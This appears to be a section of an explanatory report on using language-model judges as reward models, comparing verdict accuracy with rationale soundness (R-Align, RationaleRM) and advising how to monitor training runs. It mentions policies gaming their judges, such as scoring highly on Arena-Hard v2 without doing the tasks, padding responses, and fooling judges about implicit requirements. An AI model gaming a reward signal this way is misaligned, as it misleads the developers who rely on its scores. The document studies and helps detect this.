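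*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. The judges checked each response against a list of criteria and gave either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10 for each. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the scores were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Policies trained with the scores still did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the scores produced fewer ties. Most of the differences were small, and the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, was from the same model family as the judge.

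They also had the judge write its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In 12 of 16 settings, policies scored highest when the critique came after the verdict. With a weak judge, for example, one policy scored 0.414 on a test of research questions when the critique came after the verdict, 0.398 without a critique, and 0.371 when the critique came first. A critique written after the verdict can't have changed it, so the gap between 0.414 and 0.398 must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. The lower score when the critique came first may reflect a real effect, since a weak judge's reasoning can lead it to a wrong verdict.

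Fixed benchmarks are more useful when the reward model only chooses among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a model picked the best of several responses. The policy isn't trained in that use, so it can't learn the reward model's weaknesses. The paper found that RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model lineage.

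### Do sound reasons make better rewards?

If verdict accuracy is a poor guide, the soundness of a judge's reasons may be a better one. The main evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who used several judges to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Each judge compared the policy's responses with another model's, and the policy got +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. A response much longer than the other model's also got −1, so the policy couldn't win by padding.

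Two of them were the untrained Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, which scored similarly on benchmarks (87.9 and 88.5 percent on RewardBench 2, for example). The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, whose reasons were sounder, but collapsed with the Reward Reasoning Model.

The judges' model families could also explain this result. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, while the Reward Reasoning Model comes from an older Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

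Lai and colleagues then compared each judge's benchmark results with the average performance of the policy it trained. The fidelity score, which counts only right verdicts with sound reasons, correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Verdict accuracy correlated with it at only 0.22 to 0.38.

That contrast rests on about seven judges, and the large gap appears only when one of them, the Reward Reasoning Model, is included. It has a different lineage from the other six, which are all Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B or versions that Lai and colleagues trained from these. Among those six, for which the paper lists policy results, the correlations work out at 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor on each benchmark, but verdict accuracy is no longer a weak one.

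A fairer test starts from one model and changes only the judge's training reward. The next table compares untrained judges, judges trained on verdicts alone, and judges trained with R-Align, which also requires sound reasons. The second column gives the policy's average over all eight tests. The other two give separate averages for the five tests that a program can mark, which cover maths, science, coding and following exact instructions, and the three that a language model marks.

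| Judge that supplied the rewards | All eight tests | Marked by a program | Marked by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

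R-Align beat verdict-only training by 2.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 14 billion. It did better on both groups of tests at both sizes, which makes the advantage more believable. But at 8 billion parameters it did worse on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. The starting policy scored 32.0, and training lowered that to 30.3 with the verdict-only judge and 26.9 with R-Align.

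The split also shows that no judge improved the policy on the tests that a program marks. All the overall gains came from tests that a language model marks, including Arena-Hard v2, where the Meta and Yale policies did so well without doing the tasks. The gains may still be real, because the training prompts were mostly conversation and the starting policy was already good at maths and code, but someone would have to read the responses to be sure.

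Verdict-only training also made an 8-billion-parameter judge more accurate but no better as a source of rewards. The policy trained on its rewards did slightly worse overall than the one that used the untrained judge, and 3.5 points worse on the tests that a program can mark.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a larger gain from RationaleRM, which rewards a judge for matching human reasons. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter policy for 90 steps with either a verdict-only judge or the RationaleRM judge, then tested it on Arena-Hard v2. Its creative writing score rose from 41.1 percent to 62.0 with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1 with the RationaleRM judge. The difference between those two results is much larger than their margins of error, which are under two points each way. On hard prompts, the policy scored 19.1 with the verdict-only judge and 21.2 with the RationaleRM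 judge, and the margins of error overlap.

The researchers think creative writing benefited more because its prompts often contain implicit requirements, such as a word limit or a required element, and a verdict-only judge is more easily fooled into thinking they are met. That is plausible, but the RationaleRM judge was also more accurate, so better verdicts alone may have improved the policy. R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge separates the two explanations somewhat better, since its accuracy hardly changed on two of three benchmarks while its reasons became much sounder. Neither experiment repeated the policy training, so we don't know how much of a two-point gain could be luck.

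### Checking a training run

A developer who trains a policy with a judge can catch many of these failures during the run. The most important precaution is to keep a second evaluator out of training. It should come from a different model family, and it shouldn't have labelled the judge's data or written its rubrics or example rationales. In the Meta and Yale study, the evaluator had supplied both the scores and the reasoning that the judges learned from, and it missed the failure completely. Where part of the task has checkable answers, a program that checks them is better still. A modest number of human ratings is more useful than a third model.

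The developer regularly scores responses to the same held-out prompts with both the training judge and the second evaluator. If the judge's score keeps rising while the other levels off or falls, more training is likely to do harm. A sudden jump in both scores is also a reason to stop and investigate, because the worst failure at Meta and Yale first appeared that way. The check needs many comparisons, because 80 leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and 400 reduce it to about 5.

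Somebody also has to read the responses, including some of the highest-scoring ones and a random sample. It helps to read many from the same stage of training together, because you can't see repetition like the shared opening line in a single response. The reader should first ask whether the response does what the user wanted, then whether it does it well.

Developers should also use policy results to choose which version of the judge to use. They can train a separate small policy with each of three or four saved versions and keep the version whose policy does best with the second evaluator, even if another is more accurate on a benchmark. Short trials take little compute but can miss a decline that begins late, so the full run needs the same monitoring. If developers save the policy frequently during that run, they can go back to its best point. That point will look somewhat better than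 it is because they chose it for its high score, so the final comparison should use new prompts and, if possible, people who had no part in choosing it.
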